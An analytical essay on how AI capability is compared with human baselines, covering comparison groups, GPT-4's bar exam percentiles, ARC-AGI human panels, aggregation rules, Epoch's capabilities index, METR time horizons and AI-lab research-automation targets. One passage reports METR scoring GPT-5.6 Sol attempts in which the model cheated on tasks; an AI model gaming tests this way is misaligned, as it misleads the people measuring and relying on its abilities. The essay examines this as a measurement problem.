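Using one label for several groups causes confusion. *VISTA* (2026), a study of how AI systems reason in visual games and puzzles, takes its "human references" from three benchmarks. The first reference is the upper-median score among members of the public who completed a level on their first try, the second is the median among 106 people recruited online, and the third is the average of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. *VISTA* describes each group, but a reader who saw only the results could easily assume that "human" meant the same group each time. *AwarenessBench*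 (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, avoids this by recruiting high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers as separate groups.

### Taking the measurement

Once researchers have chosen a group, they need a sample that resembles it and is large enough to support their claim. Claims about the best people need the largest samples. If a share p of the population belongs to some top group, a random sample of n people has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one member of that group. For the top 1 per cent, that chance is 18 per cent with 20 people, 63 per cent with 100 and about 95 per cent with 300. Even a sample of 300 would include an average of only three people from the top 1 per cent, which is too few to show how well such people usually do.

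Researchers can recruit known experts instead of hoping to find them in a random sample. They then need other evidence, such as exam results or chess ratings, that these people are near the top.

Estimating a median takes fewer people, but still more than many studies use. *AwarenessBench* has twelve people in each group. If a system outscored six of the twelve engineers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such engineers it would outscore would run from about 21 to 79 per cent. If it outscored 500 of 1,000 engineers, the interval would run from about 47 to 53 per cent.

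Small samples are one of several common faults in human baselines. A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which Romero and colleagues summarise, also found participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results without any estimate of uncertainty. For the "gold-standard" baseline in *TASE* (2025), a language benchmark, three native speakers each of Chinese, English and Korean answered 200 questions, while the models answered 1,000. The difference in questions probably did little harm, because models scored almost the same on the short set as on the full one. The sample size is a bigger limitation, because three people per language can show that a native speaker is able to do the tasks, but not how much native speakers differ.

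Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, worked examples and answer format, as well as the same tools. *GAIN* (2026), which tests how models decide when a rule conflicts with a goal, comes close. Its human participants, who were at least 23 and had work experience, read the same text as the models but answered by clicking a button, while the models produced formatted output. Seven people judged each of the 1,200 scenarios, so the results also show how much people disagree. Dummy scenarios that specified which answer to choose exposed participants who weren't reading.

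The rules on tools are harder to match. *AwarenessBench* allowed pen and paper, calculators and electronic dictionaries but banned search engines and chatbots. A language model can recall much of what it read in training without a search engine, so banning them restricts the people more than the model.

Equal conditions can still produce an unfair comparison. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Firestone's 2020 distinction between performance and competence. A person or machine may be able to do a task but fail it because of how the tester presents it. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games without instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness, which is software around the model that helps it keep track of what has happened. On another game it scored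 zero either way. The foundation excludes such harnesses from its official scores because people can build their own knowledge of the games into them, and the human players had no such help.

Participants also need a reason to try. *AwarenessBench* paid $70 for a test of up to five hours, or $14 an hour for someone who used all of that time. The *ARC-AGI-3* study paid $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game solved. Some participants abandoned hard games to look for easy ones, perhaps because of the bonus, and the foundation excluded their sessions. Excluding them is reasonable, but it probably raises the human score, so researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see any results.

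People can also stop before their time runs out. Players of *ARC-AGI-3* had about 20 minutes per game, with a hard limit of 30, but the median failed attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. Some of these players would probably have failed anyway, while others might have succeeded if they had continued. The failure rate therefore reflects patience as well as ability. Other tests, such as those of the evaluation organisation METR, use the time people take as the measure of difficulty.

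A percentile should come with a margin of error. Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty: poor tasks, tasks that don't isolate the ability being measured, and the randomness of AI systems, which can give very different answers to the same prompt. The choice of participants adds another, since a different sample of people would produce a different median.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in any human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. It asks developers without a baseline to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that readers can't fully interpret a result that lacks a human baseline they would expect.

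### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4's bar exam result is a clear example of how a percentile depends on the comparison group. When OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it a score of 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, and puts its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at about the 10th. The report describes GPT-4's performance on most of the professional and academic exams as "human-level".

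OpenAI did not explain how it had arrived at the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. A matching unofficial estimate comes from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at about the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeat takers score much lower than first-timers. On a chart for a July exam, GPT-4 is at about the 68th percentile.

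About 23 per cent of July candidates are repeat takers too. Martínez therefore estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-timers only, and then among those who passed, since only they could become lawyers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
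| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

Limiting the comparison to candidates who passed lowers GPT-4's ranking because it removes many of the people GPT-4 outscored. Martínez's estimates imply that roughly 30 of every 100 first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 outscored about 62 of the 100, including those 30, so it outscored only about 32 of the 70 who passed, or 46 per cent.

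The bottom two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, doubled the first-timers' average on the multiple-choice half to get an average for the whole exam, and inferred the spread of scores from New York's pass rate. For candidates who passed, the abstract gives the 48th percentile and the results section gives the 45th. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the essay score because the grading departed from the official procedure.

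The 90th percentile figure can still be true of February candidates. The mistake was to leave out which candidates it referred to, so readers could take it as a comparison with lawyers. Even the bottom row compares GPT-4 with people who have just passed an exam, not with lawyers at work, and Martínez points out that the exam's multiple-choice questions don't resemble what lawyers do. The candidates also sat the exam without books, whereas GPT-4 had been trained on an enormous amount of text.

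The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also shows that a test can limit which percentiles are measurable. GPT-4 earned the top mark in Advanced Placement Biology, an exam for American high-school students, but OpenAI reported this as the 85th percentile because 15 per cent of candidates get that mark. No score on this exam could show that a system had reached the 90th percentile. Setting a level there would require a harder test, since a better sample of people would not be enough.

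### One person or a panel

GPT-4's rank changed because the comparison group changed. But two figures from the same group can also set very different standards, as the human results for ARC-AGI-2 show. Each visual puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid in a pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, reported an average human score of 60 per cent. It also reported 100 per cent for a "human panel", because at least two people had solved each task within two attempts.

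The 100 per cent follows from how the researchers chose the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes testing 407 people on a larger pool of tasks and keeping a task only if at least two people solved at least part of it. Between two and ten people attempted each retained task. Some hard tasks can pass this filter by luck. If only one person in five could solve a task, a random group of ten would include at least two solvers about 62 per cent of the time.

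The panel score shows that the tasks are solvable, but not that any one person can solve them all. The panel could score 100 per cent without anyone solving even half the tasks. An AI system that scored 80 per cent would be well above the average participant and well below the panel, so people could cite the same study to claim that it had or had not passed human level.

Even the human average depends on which attempts researchers count and how they group them. Chollet and colleagues report that participants succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts in the original pool. For the final benchmark, they report 66 per cent when they count every attempt equally and 75 per cent when they group results by task. All three figures are correct, but a system scoring 65 per cent would be above the first and below the other two.

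The older ARC-AGI-1 has the same gap. Two people who attempted its private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent, while ARC Prize gives an average of 64.2 per cent for a panel on the public tasks. *H-ARC* (2024) randomly assigned about ten online participants to each public task and found that at least one of them solved the task in 98.8 per cent of cases. It treats this as evidence of what human intelligence can do in principle. The result is more persuasive coming from ordinary internet users than from AI researchers, but it combines the successes of different people.

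*ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogies between distant subjects, shows how the gap can arise. Participants averaged about 69 per cent, but 96 per cent of the 200 tasks were solved by at least two people. One task draws on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Only one of six participants knew the law, and that person solved the task. A low average on such a task is a poor measure of people's reasoning, because most of them lacked a fact they needed.

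ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* repeats the claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. Its results for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the fourteen who tried another did. The private games used for official scores are harder, so the success rate on them may well be lower.

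ARC-AGI-3 also scores how efficiently a system plays. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, its score is (h/a)², up to a cap. The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count. ARC Prize changed it to the median player's because one lucky early choice could produce a baseline that even a very good player would struggle to match. If the second-best player took 10 actions on a level and the median player took 14, a system that took 20 would score 25 per cent against the former and 49 per cent against the latter. Across the whole benchmark, however, the changes to scoring raised results by only about half a percentage point.

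This median leaves out anyone who failed to finish the level, much as Martínez's last comparison leaves out candidates who failed the bar exam. On a hard level, the median player may be drawn from only two or three people who finished. Matching that player means being as efficient as a typical person who finished, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person.

### Does "human-level" refer to anything?

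Some critics think better measurement would not solve these problems. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the group "human" is ill-defined, so claims that a system performs at human level "lack a well-defined reference point". People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is also no agreed list of tasks or way to combine abilities, and no fixed allowance of time or equipment.

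One reply is that researchers can supply whatever is missing. "GPT-4 outscored about 62 per cent of first-time candidates on the bar exam" specifies a group and a test. It may be inaccurate, but anyone with the candidates' scores could check it. Majumdar's own approach supports this reply, since he argues that a claim about AGI becomes meaningful once it specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of performance and a resource budget. By the same reasoning, a claim about human level should become meaningful if it also specifies the people used for comparison.

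Romero and colleagues add that other units of measurement also began as conventions. The metre was originally defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and James Watt used horsepower to compare machines with something his customers knew. A human baseline can likewise be set by convention, without identifying an essential human, as long as everyone uses the same one.

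However, Majumdar is right about the phrase on its own, and people do use it that way. In a discussion under the essay *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, one commenter had always understood the term to mean the intelligence of the average person, while another took it to cover anything between the 10th and the 100th percentile on the tasks in question. A system at the 20th percentile would be human-level by the second definition but not by the first.

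The essay also raises a different objection, which a precise definition does not answer. Even if everyone agreed to use the median, the essay finds no reason why overtaking half of humanity should matter more than reaching an IQ of 95, 107 or 126. This seems right for risk, since a system doesn't suddenly become more dangerous when it passes the median person. But the median can be a useful measure without being a turning point, just as it is useful to know when water reaches 50 degrees Celsius even though the water doesn't change at that temperature.

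### When an average describes nobody

An average is informative when most people score close to it, because we can then use it to predict roughly how any one of them will perform. It can also be useful when people differ widely, if the decision concerns their total output. A company with 200 translators can use their average speed to work out how many pages they will translate, even if some work twice as fast as others.

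An average score is misleading when people fall into separate groups. In one ARC-AGI-3 game with six levels, eight of the ten best players finished all six and the other two got stuck after the second. Their average was 5.2 levels, so a machine that completed five would be close to the human average but unlike any of these players. Translation from Japanese is a more extreme case, since nearly everyone either has some training or can't start. For results like these, researchers should report the share of people who succeed instead of an average score.

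A record can also combine several people's results. For each ARC-AGI-3 game, the ARC Prize Foundation calculates a "best first-run playthrough" by combining the fewest actions anyone needed on each level. If different people set the records on different levels, no single player achieved the total.

A system that was only slightly above the human median in every ability would have a profile that few people share. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median in all ten of their cognitive faculties would match at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The actual proportion is higher because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others. If scores were normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between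 every pair of faculties, it would be one in eleven.

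## Turning scores into a level

After comparing a system with people on many tasks, testers have a list of scores. To place the system at a single capability level, they need an aggregation rule, which is a way of combining those scores into one result. Different rules can put the same system at different levels, and testers can't tell from the scores alone which rule is right.

### One profile, several levels

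Suppose testers compare a system with skilled adults in five areas, and it scores at the 99th percentile in mathematics, the 95th in programming, the 90th in writing, the 60th in planning and the 20th in negotiation. These figures are invented, but the percentile profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose would have the same form. On Morris and colleagues' scale, a general system must reach the 50th percentile on "most" tasks to be Competent and the 90th to be Expert.

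If "most" means a simple majority, three areas out of five are enough, so the system is Expert. The median score also makes it Expert, but the mean, 72.8, makes it Competent. If the level depends on the weakest area, the system is below Competent and presumably Emerging, since somebody at the 20th percentile of trained negotiators probably still negotiates better than most untrained people.

| Aggregation rule | Result for this profile | Level |
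|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (median) | 90 | Expert |
| Mean | 72.8 | Competent |
| Four areas out of five | 60 | Competent |
| Weakest area | 20 | Below Competent |

Morris and colleagues leave the required share open but mention passing 90 per cent of a benchmark as one possible rule. With five equally weighted areas, a system would have to pass all five to reach 90 per cent, so the invented system would fall from Expert to Emerging.

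The best rule depends on how the system will be used. The mean makes sense for a company that gives the system many separate jobs and can offset bad results in one with good results in another. The weakest area matters more when a single job needs every ability, as when a system has to plan a purchase, negotiate the price and write the contract on its own. The majority rule is the hardest to defend for either use, because the system's negotiation score could fall from the 20th percentile to zero without affecting its level.

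A geometric mean is a compromise between averaging and judging by the weakest area. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses a weighted version to combine ten scores for qualities such as planning, memory and coordination with others. For five equally weighted scores, we multiply them and take the fifth root. The invented profile gets 63, about ten points below its ordinary mean, because the geometric mean penalises unevenness. If the negotiation score fell to the 1st percentile, the ordinary mean would still be 69, but the geometric mean would drop to 35, which is below Competent.

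A geometric mean is zero if any score in it is zero. If Hendrycks and colleagues used one instead of adding up their ten domain scores, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to zero because it scored zero on long-term memory. Chojecki calls their score "non-compensatory in spirit", meaning that strengths can't make up for severe weaknesses. That is true of a score of 100, which requires full marks in every domain, but below 100 the points are added, so strengths in some domains can make up for weaknesses in others.

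Chojecki later adopted the weakest-area rule in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* and added that a system must keep passing when testers make limited changes to the tasks and their setting. This condition makes it harder to reach a level by training for one version of a test.

How testers divide the areas also affects the result. Suppose they split negotiation into bargaining and mediation, and the system is at the 20th percentile in both. A majority now requires four areas out of six. The fourth-best score is 60, so the system drops from Expert to Competent even though its abilities haven't changed.

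Small measurement errors can have the same effect. The invented system is Expert under the majority rule only because its writing score is exactly 90. A score of 89 would make it Competent, though its mean would fall by just 0.2 points. Many human baselines include so few people that testers could rarely tell those two scores apart.

### Order and distance

Another problem with averaging is that it treats differences between scores as meaningful amounts, which they are only on some kinds of scale. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several kinds, including ordinal and interval scales. An ordinal scale gives only the order. For example, a marathon's second-place runner finished ahead of the third, but the gap could be one second or ten minutes. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, as with clock times, where the hour from one to two o'clock is as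 long as the hour from five to six.

Levels based on percentiles are ordinal, since percentiles don't show how far apart people are. The majority rule and the weakest-area rule still work because they use only the order of the scores. A mean also uses the distances between scores, so stretching or compressing the scale can change it even if every score keeps its rank.

If the invented system were at the 99.9th percentile in both mathematics and programming, its mean percentile would be 74, or Competent. But psychologists often assume that abilities follow a bell curve. On such a curve, the distance from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile is about four times the distance from the 80th to the 90th, although both gaps are about ten percentile points. Averaging the system's positions on the curve and converting the result back to a percentile gives about 92, or Expert. Neither calculation contains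 a mistake, but they make different assumptions about how far apart people are in ability.

Ordinary test scores also don't rise in proportion to ability. On a test with fifty school sums and fifty research problems, a modest improvement in mathematics could raise a system's score from 10 to 50 per cent, but getting from 50 to 60 per cent might take a much larger one.

### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

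Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse human exams, tries to recover the missing distances from the pattern of answers. It assumes that the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The common version with two numbers per question is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. If a is 1, the chance rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88 per cent when it is two units above. If a is 3, a single unit raises it to 95 per cent. The chance of a correct answer, plotted against ability, forms an S-shaped curve.

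Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded answers. These values allow comparisons between people who took different exams, as long as the exams are linked. If Anna took an easy exam and a medium one, and Ben took the same medium exam and a hard one, the medium exam links the easy and hard exams.

AI researchers need such links because benchmarks quickly become useless. Early models score close to zero on the hard ones, and recent models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies a version of the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairings. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for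 its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive.

The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, to zero, which gives GPT-4 an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. The ECI uses a different convention and puts GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI has scored GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. Ho and colleagues suggest reading differences as fractions of a familiar one, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Astra's lead over GPT-5 is about 0.7 times that jump.

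A single ability number predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81 per cent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number can't fully describe a model. They point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index, much as splitting negotiation changed the level of the invented system.

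### Does general capability have a vertical axis?

One sceptical argument from 2026 is that such an index can rank models, but the distances between scores don't mean much. According to this argument, general capability has no good vertical axis, because no known scale makes each step up the same gain in ability. A chart of scores over time therefore can't show whether AI progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down.

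The argument relies heavily on a comparison with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Ho and colleagues found that equal steps on their scale multiply the time horizon by the same factor. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 units above GPT-4, and GPT-5 scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. The paper's conversion formula gives the three models time horizons of about 4, 23 and 181 minutes, so the second step is about eight times as large as the first when measured in minutes. Progress across these models therefore looks steady on the scale but explosive in time horizons.

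The logarithm of a time horizon seems a more sensible measure of capability than the number of minutes, which leads to strange conclusions. METR, which introduced time horizons in 2025, estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step between these two versions would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The time people need for a task may also grow exponentially with its difficulty, which would support using the logarithm. But choosing the logarithm because the result looks reasonable means relying on a prior idea of how fast capability grew.

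Item response theory also requires this choice, because the S-shaped curve determines the distances between models. Ho and colleagues chose their curve mainly for simplicity, and a somewhat different one might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. They also assumed that the curves for all benchmarks are shifted or stretched versions of the same basic shape. Without such an assumption, the scores would establish the order of the models but not the distances between them.

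The choice of benchmarks could also distort the trend, because researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. In 2024, developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering, and at about the same time researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. Progress may have doubled in speed, or the newer tests may have been unusually sensitive to the newer models' strengths. METR found a similar acceleration, but its suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that may distinguish between models more sharply, so the same distortion could have affected both results.

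Finally, even a perfect scale for answering test questions would not measure general capability. The same is true of log-perplexity, a model's average prediction error on held-out text. Researchers can measure it precisely, but equal reductions in error need not bring equal gains in what the model can do.

A defender of the ECI can reply that the index predicts things it was not built to predict, which a meaningless number would not do. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of the models with known time horizons to fit a line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon. On the remaining models, the line explained 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the individual benchmarks they could test. The sceptic's point about the curve also has limited practical effect, since a different reasonable curve would probably change the details of the chart more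 than its general shape.

The defender can add that many uses don't require a meaningful unit. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates models' capability in a similar way to track the price of AI services after adjusting for quality. Its capability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, but changing either wouldn't change the price index. Anyone who distrusts the choice of benchmarks can rerun the method on a different set.

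These replies work well for ranking and comparing models, even ones that never took the same tests, but less well for claims about acceleration, which depend on the distances between scores. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated histories of steady progress, it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of them. They recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation.

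The ECI has a more basic limitation for assigning a human-referenced level, because its scale includes no human scores. A score of 167 doesn't show whether a system matches the median adult or the best expert. Giving people the same benchmarks might not solve this. A typical adult would probably do well on simple visual physics and get almost nothing right on research mathematics, so a single number could describe people badly even if it summarises language models well.

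### Levels based on the human population

Romero and colleagues grade tasks by the share of the world's population that could do them. Their scales keep 18 kinds of demand separate, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other people's minds.

They took their human results from two international school tests (PISA and TIMSS), an online reasoning test, a two-minute test taken by about 168,000 middle-aged and older British adults, and a set of 401 questions answered by 189 people in the United States and Britain. They left out questions that needed pictures.

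A language model then used written rubrics to rate each question's demands from 0 to 5 or above. For example, a question might require little vocabulary but a lot of arithmetic. The ratings did not depend on how many people had answered the question correctly.

Language models then estimated what share of the whole world's population would answer each question correctly. In one PISA question, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 per cent succeeded. The prompt told the model to consider differences in schooling, what adults forget after leaving school, and cognitive decline, among other things. If the model estimated 8 per cent, the question would be at level 1.1 with a base of 10, because −log₁₀(0.08) is about 1.1.

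Finally, Romero and colleagues compared the rubric ratings with these estimates. The original rubrics assumed that each step up made success about ten times rarer for every ability, but the researchers found large differences between abilities. A step made success about 5 times rarer for knowledge but only 1.6 times rarer for comprehension, so three steps would cut the share of people who succeed about 130-fold for knowledge and only fourfold for comprehension. Without a correction, a system rated 4 for both would seem equally impressive in both. After adjusting the scales to make ratings comparable across abilities, Romero and colleagues conclude that, compared with people, current AI systems are further ahead in knowledge than in other abilities.

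The correction was unusable for social understanding because higher difficulty ratings went with higher estimated success. Romero and colleagues think this probably happened because they had too few examples at the higher levels. This would be a serious gap for anyone who wanted to use the scales to compare machines with leaders.

The estimates of world performance are also less reliable than the method's best results suggest. Romero and colleagues tested them by giving language models the results of one group, such as men or the pupils of one country, and asking for the result of everyone who took the test. On the online reasoning test, the models were wrong by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for simply assuming that everyone performed like the group. On TIMSS, the models' average errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the simple assumption,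 and they were worse at ranking the questions by difficulty.

The TIMSS errors also followed a cultural pattern. For a cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the models' estimates correlated with the real results at about 0.59. For a cluster that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the estimates were practically useless for telling which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues present this as a way to measure cultural distance. But a scale for the world population has to work for places like Indonesia, which has far more people than Australia.

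Even perfect estimates would measure how rare an ability is, which is not quite the same as how hard it is. Very few people can read Morse code, mainly because few have a reason to learn it, so a system that can read it would get a high level for a skill many people could learn in a few months. The population also includes babies and people with dementia, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, so "human-level" may be an easier standard than it sounds. And because the result is a profile of separate abilities, anyone who wants a single level still has to choose a rule for combining them.

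### How often, how long and at what price

A capability level also depends on how often the system has to succeed. METR's time horizons make this unusually clear, because METR publishes them for success rates of both 50 and 80 per cent. It times skilled people on tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then records which tasks a model completes. The formula for the model's chance of success closely resembles the one from item response theory:

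P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and a is again the steepness of the curve. The logarithm of the horizon replaces ability, and the logarithm of the task time replaces difficulty. With natural logarithms and a steepness of 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 7 minutes. The steepness of 1 is there to keep the arithmetic easy, but on any curve of this form the horizon gets shorter as the required success rate rises.

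The required success rate can also change how large an improvement looks. Opus 4.6's horizon was almost two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5's at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about 40 per cent longer at 80 per cent. A programmer who can check the work and try again may care more about the horizon at 50 per cent. A hospital that needs a correct dose the first time should want a success rate well above 80 per cent.

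The task times depend on whom METR times. In one comparison, METR's own engineers finished tasks from its codebase about ten times faster than outside programmers who were new to it, so a "two-hour task" can take twelve minutes for somebody who knows the code. A time horizon also doesn't measure how long the model takes, which may be minutes for a two-hour task.

METR's results are least certain for the most capable systems. METR has measured human times for only a small number of long tasks, so a few results can greatly change a strong model's horizon. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Two months earlier, it had corrected its modelling and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR does not seem to have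 published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

Testers must also decide how to count attempts in which the model cheats. In June 2026 METR reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted these attempts, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, succeeds without cheating in five, cheats in two and fails in three. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and about 63 per cent if the testers discard those attempts. Counting cheating as failure seems right for measuring what a user can rely on. But a model that finds a way around the test may have more ability than its other attempts show, and this would matter to someone assessing its dangers.

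Cost matters because developers can often improve a result by letting a model reason for longer or try several times. When Ho and colleagues found several results for a model under different test settings, they used the highest. This is reasonable for estimating the best a model can do, but it can hide how much that result costs. Suppose a system matches the median translator for $1 a page and reaches the 90th percentile for $500. It is Competent at $1 a page and Expert at $500, a price at which most customers would hire a person instead.

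Chojecki tries to keep hidden spending from affecting comparisons between systems. He counts charges for outside services, computing time and the minutes human operators spend helping, and he keeps the accounting rules fixed while systems compete. Without such rules, a developer could move a system up a level just by increasing its budget.

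## Using a level as a target, and what it does to forecasts

A developer who promises to reach a capability level by a certain date should say beforehand which tasks count, how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. Otherwise the developer can decide these things after seeing the results. OpenAI's two best-known targets don't specify most of them.

Sam Altman announced two targets for OpenAI in October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, he set September 2026 as the date for an "intern-level" research assistant and March 2028 for a stronger system that would count as a researcher. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached the first target and was making strong progress towards the second.

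### The research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "research intern" for a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction". Some of these tasks should take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition mentions skilled researchers only to indicate the size of the tasks and, despite the name, doesn't compare the system with interns. It also sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help, so a system that finished one such task in ten, with a person correcting it every hour, could arguably qualify.

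Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent produces anything useful, so a researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each reaches 3.1 agent-workdays. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) nevertheless described the 3.1 figure as more than three days of "research output". eWeek more accurately described it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

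Other figures are closer to research itself. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown a lot. Staff were asking for technical help less often in one of the main internal channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

The most direct evidence is how often agents complete the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI had another AI agent classify the outcomes, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. It counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could check, and left out uncertain cases. This may overstate the agents' success rates, because a clear sign of success also helps an agent correct itself as it works.

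People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. If agents succeeded on 60 of every 100 such tasks, fewer than 30 of those successes would be unaided. Human interns need help too, and OpenAI's definition allows for it. An intervention could also range from a one-line correction to rescuing a failing attempt, and the rate may have fallen as the agents improved. But these tasks take a person one working day at most, while the definition refers to a few days. OpenAI also found that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

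Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern,’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. That is a good reason to want a second opinion, but the claim is plausible, partly because it is modest. METR's May estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours, or two working days, at a 50 per cent success rate. The harder question for OpenAI is what result would have made it announce a miss.

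### The researcher planned for 2028

OpenAI's second target is a system that can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Kahn explains that this AI researcher would go beyond an intern by setting its own research questions and running experiments with less human input.

But OpenAI's wording doesn't require the system to choose its own questions, and a good intern could probably satisfy it. Whether OpenAI meets the target in March 2028 may therefore depend on whose description people use.

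So far, the published evidence is mostly about the intern. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, and people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. If Kahn's description is right, the planning share should rise well before the deadline, and outsiders can watch for that increase.

Under a more testable target, the system might be given a research area and a fixed computing budget, and have to choose a question and produce a result without further help. It would pass if outside researchers, not knowing which results came from people, rated its work at least as highly as the median project by OpenAI's staff in eight cases out of ten. People could dispute every part of this target, but they could tell whether the system had met it.

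### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measures something similar without setting a deadline. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement.

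Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, build and test a solution, and deploy it.

In February, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work. By August it led 26 per cent, and more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, though none was at AL5. Nearly two-thirds was therefore at AL3, with a person closely directing the work.

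"Leads" is a confusing word here because someone who leads a research team usually decides what the team works on and answers for the result. A system at AL4 does neither, so it is more like a capable employee with a brief. The 26 per cent is not evidence that Claude would meet a human-leader benchmark.

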